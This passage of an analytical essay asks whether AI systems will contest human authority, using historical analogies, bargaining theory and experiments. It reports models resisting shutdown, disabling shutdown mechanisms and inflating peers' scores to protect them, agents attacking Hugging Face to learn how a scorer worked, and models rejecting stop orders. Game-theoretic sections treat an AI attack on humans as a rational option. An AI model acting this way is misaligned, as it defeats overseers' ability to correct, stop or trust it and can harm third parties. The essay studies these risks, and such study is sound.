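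In the comments, several readers suggested what the threshold might be. A human expert takes 20 to 30 years to train, but an AI system could copy itself in minutes and might also think much faster. One commenter imagined waking up for a single day each month while everyone else carried on, and expected to be overwhelmed by the changes after a few such days. These advantages are plausible, but they are guesses about possible AI systems and do not establish that a threshold exists.

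Another commenter doubted that greater intelligence must win, citing the game of chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, both die. A driver who visibly commits to going straight can beat a cleverer opponent, whose best response is then to swerve. Humans could use the same tactic when threatening to disconnect AI systems. If equipment cut the power to any data centre that ignored an official order, and no official could stop it, an AI system would do better to obey. This is another thing no ape could do. The tactic works only while the AI system cannot disable the equipment and has not made a similar commitment first.

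### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

The wolves and gelada monkeys mentioned earlier come from an essay that uses many such cases to argue that AI systems would probably leave humans alone. It divides peaceful relations between species into three kinds. In mutualism, both sides benefit, as when humans protect bees because they need them to pollinate crops. In avoidance, one side keeps away from the other because conflict would do it more harm than good, as when swimmers move away from jellyfish instead of trying to wipe them out. In indifference, one side ignores the other, as people ignore most plankton. The essay argues that greater capability would make it easier for an AI system to destroy humans but also easier to avoid them or work with them, so there is no reason to expect destruction more often than in the past.

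The essay accepts that indifference can be deadly, as it has been for many rainforest animals. Its confidence comes from counting relations between species, but most of those are between species that barely interact. Examples such as plankton therefore tell us little about humans and AI systems, which already deal with each other constantly, under rules that at least one of them has to make.

We also don't know that greater capability would make overriding human decisions and working around them easier by the same amount. Suppose an AI system needed 10 units of effort to override human decisions and 4 to work around them, so it worked around them. If it became more capable, overriding them might take only 1 unit, while working around them might still take 2 because people would keep making new decisions. It would then do better to override them. With other numbers, it would keep working around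 them, so the essay's conclusion depends on an assumption about effort that we can't establish by counting species.

All three kinds of peace are compatible with one side having no say. Humans protect bees, avoid jellyfish and ignore plankton, and in each case humans make the choice. The essay describes forms of mutualism in which AI systems would in effect domesticate people, and suggests that this need not be a catastrophe, since Bengal cats no longer have to spend energy finding food. The cats still have no say in their owners' decisions. If the essay is right, extinction is less likely, but the question of supremacy and autonomy remains unresolved.

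One of its points, about communication, does bear on authority. People would gladly pay ants to work in tiny spaces or carry out discreet surveillance, as Grace has suggested, but cannot talk to them. Humans and AI systems can talk to each other, so unlike humans and gorillas, they can at least discuss who decides what.

### The Indian princely states

A closer precedent would involve two parties that could both make laws. Until 1947, Britain governed much of India directly and the rest through several hundred local rulers, whose states covered about two-fifths of the subcontinent. These rulers signed a series of treaties with Britain, beginning with Hyderabad's in 1798. A ruler typically gave up his foreign policy, paid for troops under British command and accepted a British official, called a Resident, at his court. In return, Britain protected him from his neighbours. He usually kept his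 palace, his tax revenue and most of the everyday government of his subjects. The British called their position over these rulers paramountcy.

Paramountcy gave Britain the final decision on who would succeed a ruler. In the 1840s and 1850s, Lord Dalhousie, the governor-general, refused to recognise adopted heirs in several states whose rulers had died without a son, and annexed Satara, Jhansi and Nagpur. After the rebellion of 1857, Britain promised to accept adopted heirs, but each new ruler still needed British recognition. In 1875, Britain removed the ruler of Baroda for misgovernment and approved a boy from another branch of the family as his successor.

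Britain also decided how far its own powers went. When the Nizam of Hyderabad claimed to be the British government's equal in his state's internal affairs, the viceroy, Lord Reading, replied in 1926 that British supremacy did not depend on treaties alone. Three years later, an official committee declined to set exact limits to this supremacy, known as paramountcy. The princes had signed treaties, but Britain had the final say over what those treaties meant and over who got to decide.

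Some rulers cared about authority even when their comfort was secure. In 1856, Britain offered the king of Awadh his title and a large pension if he signed over the government of his state. He refused, and Britain annexed it anyway. His refusal fits the idea that parties can contest authority when their material needs are not at stake. Britain's motives fit it less well, since Awadh was a rich province and Britain wanted the revenue.

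Most princes did not fight. In 1857, the rulers of Hyderabad and Gwalior sided with Britain. This was sensible by the takeover threshold described earlier, because they were fairly satisfied with their position, had little chance of winning a rebellion, and would have lost everything if they failed. Butterick expects an AI system that dominated humans to keep them satisfied too, since human authoritarians have long found that people resist less when given good things.

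The case also partly addresses both Vinding's criticism and the search for a threshold. The British and the princes were equally human, both had language, science and written law, and neither found the other incomprehensible. The princes still lost the final say because of differences of degree in money, troops and organisation.

The case fails as a guide to AI in several ways. Britain needed the princes, who governed large areas for it cheaply and supplied soldiers in both world wars. A sufficiently capable AI system might not need people for anything, and would then have less reason to let them keep their property. The British had also arrived from overseas as a separate power, whereas people train AI systems and own the equipment they run on.

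The roles may even be reversed at present. Humans decide whether an AI system keeps running and which model will replace it, much as Britain approved a prince's successor. Britain kept its position partly by controlling the strongest troops and forbidding the princes to conduct their own diplomacy, even with one another. People could similarly try to keep the final say over AI systems by controlling the power supply, limiting what the systems can arrange among themselves and insisting on approving each new model. However, humans may not remain the stronger party, as Britain did.

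The case of the princely states is also a single example, chosen because one side did lose its authority, so the complaint about relying on one example applies here too. The end of paramountcy also offers humans little comfort. Britain left in 1947 because a war had weakened it and a mass movement of Indians wanted it gone, so the princes owed their release to other people. Nearly all of them gave up their independence within months by joining India or Pakistan, and Hyderabad held out until Indian troops marched in in September 1948.

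## Is control over decisions already moving to AI systems?

An AI system can gain control over decisions by acting against the instructions of the people in charge of it, or those people can hand decisions over to it. Under Premise 3, some AI systems will have goals that make control worth having, so we would expect some systems to act against instructions. A handover is much weaker evidence about a system's goals. For example, a regulator could let a program decide every connection to the grid even if the program had no goal that the grid affects.

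Researchers look for unauthorised control mainly by testing language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They let a model run commands on a computer, give it a task, and see whether it does anything its instructions forbid or don't call for.

### Models that ignore a shutdown

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested whether thirteen AI models would resist being shut down. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls this the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance so far. Each model was given a list of maths problems, which it fetched one at a time with a command. Partway through, a message told the model that its next use of the command would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of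 the time.

The experimenters had told the models to solve the problems and had given them no reason to think that shutting down mattered more. When they added an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. When they told Grok 4 to comply even if this interrupted its task, its resistance was still 67 per cent. It fell to 2 per cent when they told the model that shutdown took priority over everything else.

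A team at Google DeepMind got full compliance with shutdown requests from three leading models by also explaining how to comply. The models complied even when the team told them it would wipe them and install a more capable system. They also complied in a further test where the team asked for shutdown only after the model had finished its problems.

On one reading, the models were confused about which of two instructions took priority, and they obeyed once someone clarified this. Others reply that resisting shutdown to finish some math problems is exactly what instrumental convergence predicts, and that a stronger instruction outweighs the models' reason to resist without removing it.

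Both readings fit the data, so the important question is where a system gets its goals. If it takes them from its instructions, people can keep the final say by adding a line that ranks shutdown above the task, but that line may not work if training has given the system a lasting goal of its own. The maths experiment can't distinguish these cases, because the experimenters had just given every model its goal. It also tested only one unwanted way of pursuing a goal, avoiding shutdown, and someone who relies on instructions has to think of the others in advance.

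*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes language, describes shutdown resistance as one proxy for power-seeking. A model that resists shutdown to continue solving math problems has kept itself running, but it hasn't tried to gain control over anything else.

### Seven models in charge of a server

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) looked for power-seeking more broadly. They put each of seven models in charge of a simulated server and gave it a series of ten routine jobs, such as creating an account that could only read certain files. A model counted as seeking power if, for example, it also gave itself unrestricted access that the job did not require. Each model did the series ten times under each of four conditions, for 2,800 tasks in total. In two of the conditions, the instructions included a threat to terminate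 the model if it passed fewer than 70 per cent of its tests.

An AI judge flagged 51 of the tasks for power-seeking, and human reviewers agreed about 40 of them, or 1.4 per cent of all tasks. The threat of termination did not make power-seeking more common. The judge flagged 14 tasks with no added pressure and 7 with the threat alone. These numbers are too small to show that the threat reduced power-seeking, but they do not support the idea that models seek power when they are in danger.

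The table gives the corrected rate for each model. It also gives an average score, from 0 to 1, for resisting a change of goal. Azarm and colleagues recorded this score separately.

| Model | Power-seeking, after correction | Resistance to a change of goal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% | 0.713 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% | 0.029 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% | 0.028 |
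| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% | 0.340 |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% | 0.295 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of power-seeking, partly because it kept starting later jobs on the list before anyone asked it to, guessing what they involved from their names. Azarm and colleagues think some of this was error rather than strategy.

For the scores in the last column, the experimenters sent the model a security alert during a run, ordering it to abandon its task. The alert contained a code that also appeared in the model's opening instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of these orders, reasoning that somebody had stolen the code and was impersonating the people in charge. GPT-5.2 rejected about 40 per cent and asked for a signed message, although the experiment had no way to sign one.

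This comes closer to a dispute over the final say than anything in the power-seeking column does. A model that judges which stop orders are genuine partly decides who is in control. But there is a good reason to let it check, because a model that obeyed anyone with the code would give control to anyone who stole it. The refusals seem to come more from a badly designed chain of command than from a wish to take charge, but they would obstruct an official who needed to stop the system either way.

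Longer tasks might produce more power-seeking than these short ones did. The rate was 8.7 per cent in tasks that took a model 16 to 20 steps, compared with 1 per cent in tasks that took five steps or fewer. No task allowed more than 25 steps, but companies increasingly want agents that can work for days.

### Protecting a colleague

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes another experiment, in which researchers at two Californian universities asked seven leading models to do jobs such as grading another model's work at a fictional company. If the model did its job honestly, the company would shut the other one down. Nobody asked the models to prevent the shutdown, and the instructions did not stress the importance of any goal, so the aim of finishing an assigned task can't explain the results.

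All seven models protected other models at significant rates. Some raised the scores of models that should have failed, and some disabled the shutdown mechanism. Gemini 3 Flash disabled it in 99.7 per cent of trials when the records showed it had worked well with the other model. Claude Haiku 4.5 objected openly and said the other model deserved an appeal. The lead researcher, Dawn Song, said her team did not know why. Possible causes include role-playing, copying patterns in the training data, and applying lessons about avoiding harm too widely.

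*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication, found most of the effects in the same direction as the original study, although some rates differed a good deal. It then replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would lose their job if the score was low. The four models tested this way protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI system, which is evidence against the suspicion that the models side with other AI systems against humans.

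The experiment shows how a subordinate can defeat a rule without breaking into anything. The company has the formal right to shut down any model that scores too low, but if nobody checks the scores, the grader decides which models get shut down. The experiment does not show AI systems forming a party of their own.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. They concluded in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the automated scorer for the agents' test worked.

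The agents took serious unauthorised action and harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test. But they were acting in service of a task, and wanting to know how a scorer works is not evidence of wanting to govern anyone. The incident gives limited support to premise 1, because influence over the scorer would have helped the agents pass. The finding about motive also needs some caution, because there was so much evidence that METR left much of the reading to AI agents it describes as often unreliable.

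### What it means for Claude to lead

People are handing over decisions on a much larger scale than models are taking them. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision. That figure was for August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

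Anthropic's staff keep formal authority over this work, but they keep real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, only if they understand what they approve. Their supervision could involve careful judgement or approval without scrutiny.

There is some evidence that at least part of the supervision is real. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at the company because Claude produces code faster than people can check it. There would be no bottleneck if reviewers approved everything unread, although a bottleneck also gives a company a reason to review less of the code.

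Suppose reviewers can study 30 changes a day, Claude submits 100, and Claude understands the merits of nine in ten. If the reviewers insist on studying every change, the backlog grows by 70 a day, but they keep real authority. If they approve the other 70 unread, Claude effectively decides 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 per cent, of all changes. If Claude then submits 300 a day and the reviewers still study only 30, its share rises to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, without anyone changing or breaking a rule.

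Aghion and Tirole also found that a firm can gain by keeping bosses too busy to interfere, because a human subordinate works harder at finding good options if he expects his boss to leave him alone. An AI system probably doesn't need this encouragement, so the main benefit of not checking its work is speed, which matters a great deal to a company with competitors.

Anthropic's figure measures how much of the work Claude leads. A person may still make the most important choices within that work, so the figure doesn't show how far control over decisions has moved to AI systems. Anthropic also acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. The experiment on protecting colleagues gives some reason to check such ratings by hand, but no model faced shutdown in Anthropic's case, so the same bias need not apply.

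A low rejection rate would also be inconclusive, because it could mean that the proposals were good or that nobody read them. A better test would be to mix flawed proposals in with the real ones and count how many the supervisors caught. If they caught 45 out of 50, we could be fairly confident that they still understood what they were approving.

Other people are also giving Claude more valuable work. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming tool, from October 2025 to April 2026. Using similar freelance jobs to estimate the value of each task, it found that the typical value rose by about 25 per cent. This shows growing reliance on the tool, though the person who sets a valuable task can still make all the important decisions.

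### How people could lose their leverage

If many organisations hand over decisions in this way, people might lose control of society without any AI system trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how this could happen through small improvements in AI, without a sudden leap in capability.

Their argument starts from the reasons why economies, states and cultures serve human interests at all. People have some direct control, such as voting and choosing what to buy. They also have leverage because these systems cannot work without them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken both kinds of influence:

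1. AI systems become better or cheaper than people at more kinds of work. Firms and governments that refuse to use them fall behind those that do.
2. As organisations depend less on people, they lose a reason to treat people well. Nobody has to decide to neglect anyone.
3. Losses in one area cause losses in another. Companies that earn their money through AI can influence laws and public opinion, for example, and new laws can then favour more automation.
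4. People eventually have too little influence left to reverse the process.

The second step can happen while formal rights stay the same. Suppose a government raises 100 units of revenue, 60 of them from taxes on wages. A strike that stops half of all work costs it 30 units, so it has to listen to the strikers. If automation later reduces wage taxes to 4 of the 100 units, the same strike costs it 2. Everyone still has a vote, but officials have much less to fear between elections. Some political scientists make a similar argument about governments that rely on oil revenue, although others dispute how well the evidence supports it.

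One objection is that people would have their own AI systems to advise them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, replying to Kulveit and colleagues online, doubted that this kind of failure was plausible if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what its designers intended. People could then ask their systems whether they were losing influence and what to do about it. This would make people better informed, but it might not relieve competitive pressure. A firm might learn from its AI system that automation was bad for everyone in the long run and still automate because its rivals would. Good advice also would not restore the 28 units of leverage that a striker loses in the example.

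The objection is stronger if people act early. While voters still have influence, they could tax automated firms, share out ownership or require human officials in certain posts. Kulveit and colleagues agree that people could prevent the outcome, but they think it would take extensive research, regulation and international coordination.

Another objection, from *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that this scenario and a similar one combine the gradual loss of human power with the assumption that AI keeps improving without interruption. That combination needs defending. If automation put millions of people out of work, they might buy less, protest or elect governments that restricted AI, and any of these could slow AI progress. But humans could keep losing power even if AI stopped improving, because firms and governments take years to make full use of existing technology.

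The argument is more a plausible forecast than a description of the present. We can infer little about tax revenue or elections from AI doing a quarter of the research at one AI company, and people still do most of the work that governments depend on.

### A fourth actor in society

Some scholars think AI systems have already become centres of power. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating certain advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. The gorilla in the title is the AI system, whereas in Russell's gorilla problem humans are in the position of the gorillas.

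Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues object to the usual practice of regulating AI by analogy with products, platforms or infrastructure, because each analogy leads to different and often contradictory rules. They would instead ask how five kinds of power move among the four actors: economic, epistemic (over what people know), narrative (over the stories they tell), authoritative and physical. A chatbot that millions of people consult about an election has epistemic power even though it holds no office. They want institutions that let the four actors check one another, modeled on federalism and the separation of powers.

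The proposal helps describe effective control without formal authority. A regulator who asks only which company sold a product may miss that officials in every department now follow the same model's advice. Dividing power between actors is harder to justify when one of them may not be separate from the others. A parliament can check a president because it has its own members, budget and voters. Most AI systems have none of these and run on equipment that a company owns. If the law treated such a system as a separate actor, the owner might escape blame for what the system did or gain a second voice.

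### A minister that is not a person

Albania seemed to give an AI system political authority in September 2025, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a system called Diella would join his cabinet. Diella had begun as a virtual assistant on a government website. A state agency built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). Rama said that Diella would manage and award all public tenders, but the Greek news site Reporter noted at the time that his government had given no details of human oversight.

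Diella's legal position is much weaker than the title of minister suggests. The presidential decree that appointed the cabinet made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so he holds the formal authority. Courts can also rule on whether Diella keeps operating. The actress Anila Bisha, whose face and voice Diella uses, sued the government because she had agreed to appear as the website's assistant but not as a minister. A Tirana court refused to suspend Diella immediately but agreed to hear the case, according to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026). In a speech to the United Nations in September 2026, reported in Zëri's *Rama* (2026), Rama described Diella more modestly as an AI "instrument".

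The agency that built Diella, Albania's AI minister, is under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (Sula, 2026) goes further and calls Diella a smokescreen for the theft of public money. If the allegations are true, announcing an incorruptible minister helped some officials avoid scrutiny, and the people behind the system gained control rather than the system itself.

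Several American states have moved in the opposite direction from Albania by denying AI legal personhood. A 2022 Idaho law denies it to AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and a 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI.

Legal personhood, which both people and companies have, is the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name, such as owning property, signing contracts and suing. Without it, an AI system that wanted to grow rich by lawful trade, as Barnett imagines, would need a person or company to own its earnings. These laws therefore keep one kind of formal authority from AI systems, but they do little to limit effective control, because a company's directors can follow an AI system's advice on every decision and sign the contracts themselves.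 The section "Could humans and AI systems share authority by agreement?" discusses whether people should offer AI systems legal rights in return for something.

### Contests and gifts

Most of these handovers happened without a contest. Anthropic gave Claude the work because that was faster, and nothing suggests that Claude competed with the company's researchers for the right to lead it. A handover is therefore weak evidence for premise 3. It also points to a risk that the four premises leave out, which is that people could lose the final say to systems that never had a reason to want it.

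Handing decisions to an AI system can still lead to a contest when people want them back. Suppose a ministry has 50 officials who know how to run tenders, and an AI system takes over their work. In the first year, the ministry can switch the system off and lose a few weeks. After ten years, most of the officials have retired, nobody has trained replacements, and every supplier's software is built to work with the system. The minister still has the formal right to switch it off, but doing so would stop public purchasing for months. If the system then had a goal that depended on staying in charge, it would start from a strong position without having fought for it.

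People may also come into conflict with each other over whether to hand control to AI at all. Managers who want faster work may disagree with reviewers who want to understand what they approve. A government may prefer an automated system that it controls to an independent office. In disputes like these, one group of people can use an AI system to take control from another.

Current models often help with requests to shift power. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, which on average refused 3.1 per cent of requests to gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5 per cent of requests to take it away from someone without gaining any, and 23.6 per cent of requests to take it for oneself. Refusals of these power grabs rose from 13.8 per cent when the loser was an individual to 41.3 per cent when it was a whole society, though even then the models helped more often than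 they refused.

Martorell and colleagues also rewrote the requests to come from an AI agent. The odds of refusal roughly doubled for all three kinds of request, but rose by only about 40 per cent for control requests that shifted no power. Current models therefore seem more willing to help people gain power than to help other AI systems do so. The experiment measured only what models wrote in reply to a single message, with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, so it can't show what they would do over weeks of real work.

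We can tell who gained from a handover by looking at who can replace the system. If Anthropic can swap one version of Claude for another and change what it works on, the company has gained control over research that its employees used to direct. If Albanian officials can change Diella's instructions before a tender, they control the result. If they cannot run tenders without an outside supplier's software, and only the supplier can alter it, the supplier gains. Control would have passed from people to AI only if the supplier could not correct or replace the system either.

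## Could humans and AI systems share authority by agreement?

Some well-known political thinkers denied that two parties who both want authority could divide it between them. The French jurist Jean Bodin argued in *Six Books of the Commonwealth* (1576) that every state has a single sovereign, distinguished by the power to make laws for everyone without anyone else's consent. He reasoned that if the king, the nobles and the people all had that power, no one would be left to obey.

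Thomas Hobbes, who partly blamed the English Civil War on the belief that the king shared sovereign power with Parliament, gave a further reason in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that if the sovereign is subject to the law, somebody must judge whether the sovereign has broken it, and that judge becomes the real sovereign unless someone else can judge the judge. Hobbes thought this chain had to end with someone nobody could overrule.

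Modern states already divide authority. In the United States, Congress declares war, while the states run schools and try most crimes. The president can veto a bill, two-thirds of both houses can override the veto, and a court can still strike down the resulting law. Different bodies have the final say on different questions. Premise 2 allows this because it concerns only one question at a time. Similarly, humans could set the fishing quotas in the earlier example while an AI system arranged its own machines.

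### The power to decide who decides

An agreement to divide authority also needs a way to settle who decides which questions. If an official orders an AI system to move its machines away from a fire exit, humans may see the order as a matter of public safety, while the AI system sees it as a matter of how it arranges its machines. German lawyers call the power to settle such disputes *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*, the authority to decide who has authority. This is the hardest part of the final say to share, because a party that has it can claim authority over every other question, one at a time.

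One solution is for humans and AI systems to agree that the boundary between their powers moves only if both consent, so that neither has the final say over it. The American constitution similarly prevents any single body from redrawing the boundaries alone, because amending it normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Requiring consent favours whichever side likes the existing rules better, since they stand until both want a change, and it works only while both sides respect the agreement. When eleven southern states claimed a right to leave the Union in 1860 and 1861, the constitution had no clause on whether they could, and it took four years of war to settle the question.

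Parties can also share authority without settling who has the final say. The European Union's highest court and Germany's constitutional court have disagreed for decades about which of them decides how far the Union's powers extend. In May 2020, the German court declared that the European court had exceeded its powers in a ruling on the European Central Bank's purchases of government bonds. The bank kept buying bonds, the German parliament accepted its justification for them, and neither court gave up its claim. Both sides could tolerate this because they had far more to lose from a break than from leaving the question open. Humans and AI systems might do the same on minor matters, but it would be much harder with shutdown and retraining, where the final say matters a great deal to each side.

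### Why a better deal can fail

Suppose humans and an AI system are in dispute over something worth 1. Humans have a 0.7 chance of winning a fight, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. Humans can then expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a fight, and the AI system 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The fight would destroy the other 0.2, so both sides would do better with any peaceful split that gives humans between 0.6 and 0.8. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) showed that, under very broad conditions, rational states have a deal available that both prefer to fighting. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) uses the term "inefficiency puzzle" for the question of why they sometimes fight anyway. Fearon considered three answers: private information, indivisible stakes and commitment problems.

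Private information can cause a fight when one side knows its own strength and has a reason to lie about it. Suppose humans don't know whether the AI system's probability of winning is 0.3 or 0.6. A weak system would accept a 0.2 share of authority, but a strong one would insist on 0.5. If humans offer 0.5, they keep 0.5. If they offer 0.2, they keep 0.8 when the system is weak but face a fight worth only 0.3 to them when it is strong. The low offer is better on average if humans think the system is more than 40 per cent likely to be weak. The system can't prevent a fight by announcing that it is strong, because a weak system would make the same announcement.

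Stakes are indivisible if the parties cannot split them, as with a holy site or the final say on one question. Of the three explanations, this one seems to fit premise 2 best. But *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an online essay about states racing to build AI, reports that Fearon found it less convincing than the other two, because parties usually have several issues to trade and could even draw lots. *The Causes of War*, a university lecture outline, lists shared control and side payments under the same heading.

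Powell argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem, meaning that a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side could not be held to it later. Suppose the final say cannot be divided, so humans and the AI system draw lots for it, and humans have a 0.7 chance of winning. Before the draw, the deal is worth 0.7 to humans and 0.3 to the AI system, which is more than either can expect from fighting. But if the AI system loses the draw, it has nothing, and a fight is still worth 0.2 to it. Since nothing binds it to the result, it would do better to break the agreement, and so the deal fails.

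This weakens the step from premise 2 to an actual fight. Exclusive control does not make two sides' payoffs opposed, and even when they are opposed, a damaging fight leaves room for a deal. The argument also needs a reason why humans and AI systems could not rely on each other's promises.

Powell traces three kinds of war to large, rapid shifts of power. In a preventive war, a state attacks a rival before the rival grows too strong. In a pre-emptive war, it attacks because striking first brings a large advantage. In the third kind, states fight over something that affects their future bargaining power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Rules on copying AI systems and building new ones also affect future bargaining power, because if humans conceded on them today, the AI systems would be stronger in the next negotiation.

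### An agreement over two periods

Adding a second period to the example shows how a shift in power destroys a deal. Humans and the AI system now divide something worth 1 today and something else worth 1 later. Humans would win a fight with probability 0.7 today but only 0.2 later. A fight still lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, and the winner keeps everything that is left.

If humans fight today, they can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3, and the AI system can expect 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5. If they keep the peace, humans can take all of today's 1. But a later fight would be worth only 0.2 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.1 to humans, so the AI system would not have to offer them more than 0.1 at that point.

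| Outcome | Humans | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Humans fight today | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Peace, and the AI system offers as little as it can later | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Peace, and the AI system keeps a promise to leave humans 0.4 later | 1.4 | 0.6 |

Both sides prefer the last row to fighting. But once the AI system is strong, it can offer humans 0.1 instead of the 0.4 it promised, and they can do no better than accept. Humans foresee this and fight today, even though neither side hates the other or misjudges its chances. Because the AI system can break its promise, it ends up with 0.5 instead of 0.6.

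Whether humans do better to fight today depends on how far their chance of winning will fall. If it is 0.7 today, they do better to fight only if it will later be below 0.4. If it fell only to 0.5, the AI system would have to offer them 0.4 later, so the deal in the last row would hold without any promise. Making a fight slightly more damaging to humans does not help. If the damage to them were 0.2, fighting today would be worth 1.2, but peace would be worth only 1, because the AI system could then offer them nothing later.

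An AI system can also be the side that is losing strength, for instance because its developer plans to replace it. Suppose it has a 0.3 chance of winning today and none later. Fighting today is worth 0.5 to it, so humans can prevent a fight by giving it 0.5 today, perhaps by letting it finish a project it cares about. Humans keep 0.5 today and 1 later, which is better than the 1.3 they would expect from a fight. Nobody has to rely on a promise, because humans can give the AI system the full 0.5 today. In the original example, the AI system would have to give humans more than 1 today to stop them from fighting, and there is only 1 to give.

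The numbers are invented, and nobody knows what the real ones would be. While humans are by far the stronger side, "fighting" might mean nothing more dramatic than switching a system off or refusing to build its successor.

### Promises from whoever holds power

In the earlier example of a loan, a court solved the commitment problem by ordering the borrower to repay. The economist Ronald Coase is known for the idea that parties who can bargain freely, and whose bargains are kept, will reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the rights initially. If the same were true of politics, a society would adopt efficient policies whoever held power, because the losers could always pay the powerful to change course.

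*Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (Acemoglu, 2002) explains why the Coase theorem's prediction that parties will bargain to an efficient outcome fails in politics. People who hold political power cannot bind their own future actions, because no outside agency can force them to keep a deal.

When the Indian princes joined India, the new government promised them annual payments in return for their states, and the constitution of 1950 guaranteed the payments. In 1970, the government tried to end the princes' official status, and with it the payments. The Supreme Court ruled in the princes' favour, but the following year Parliament amended the constitution and abolished the payments. The ruling did not protect the princes because they had no say over who could change the law that the court applied.

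Humans who have the final say today have difficulty making promises that AI systems can rely on, and an AI system with the final say would have the same difficulty with humans. It might sincerely offer them property and a veto over certain laws, but a veto that the system could abolish would protect them only for as long as the system wanted to keep its word.

The idea that better means of commitment would help has some experimental support. In *The Political Coase Theorem*, Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas tested the political version of Coase's idea in a laboratory and found that players reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even if some players had more ways than others. This suggests that humans and AI systems need not be equally able to bind themselves, though in a laboratory the experimenter enforces the rules.

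### Contracts and property for AI systems

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes protecting humans by giving AI systems a few legal rights. The proposal concerns moderately powerful systems that have their own goals, can plan strategically and could win or lose a fight with humans. Under present law, such a system is its owner's property. The owner may delete or retrain it, and the police and courts would side with the owner if it resisted.

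In their first model, each side can either attack, which means trying to disempower the other side permanently, or ignore the other side and pursue its own goals. The AI system's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI system attacks** | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| **AI system ignores** | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000. Each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish the AI system does not help, because a system that already expects deletion would be no worse off if it were punished.

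Salib and Goldstein consider whether a right against needless deletion and retraining would be enough. Humans could still make the AI system work for them, but they would have to treat it somewhat better, so the payoffs would be 1,500 for the system and 3,500 for humans. The system then prefers obeying to attacking, and humans prefer using it to ignoring it. But this result depends heavily on the payoffs chosen. If a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans cannot give the system the 1,000 it needs to stay peaceful and still keep the 3,000 they could get by ignoring it. Humans would also gain by revoking the right, so the system has little reason to trust that it will last.

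They prefer giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. American states that deny AI legal personhood would have to change their laws. An AI system could, for example, design a vaccine for a company in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. The two sides could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because a successful attack might leave no court to hear the case. But a court can enforce a contract for a vaccine, and each such contract makes both sides better off.

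In the model, each contract is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 contracts each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could get from a successful surprise attack. The second table shows the game when both sides expect to trade for long enough.

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI system attacks** | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| **AI system trades** | 0 and 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

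Neither side now gains by attacking a partner that is willing to trade.

All this assumes that humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they might, even if AI systems become better at every task. Suppose an AI system's goal is to discover prime numbers, and its main constraint is a shortage of computer chips. Chips that are busy guiding a repair robot can't search for primes, so the system may do better to hire people to maintain its servers and pay them with vaccine formulas or spare electricity. In this case, different material needs help to keep the peace, because humans do not need the chips. If the system is short of energy instead, keeping people alive uses up the resource it values most, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose their economic leverage as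 AI improves, which is another reason to doubt that this trade would last.

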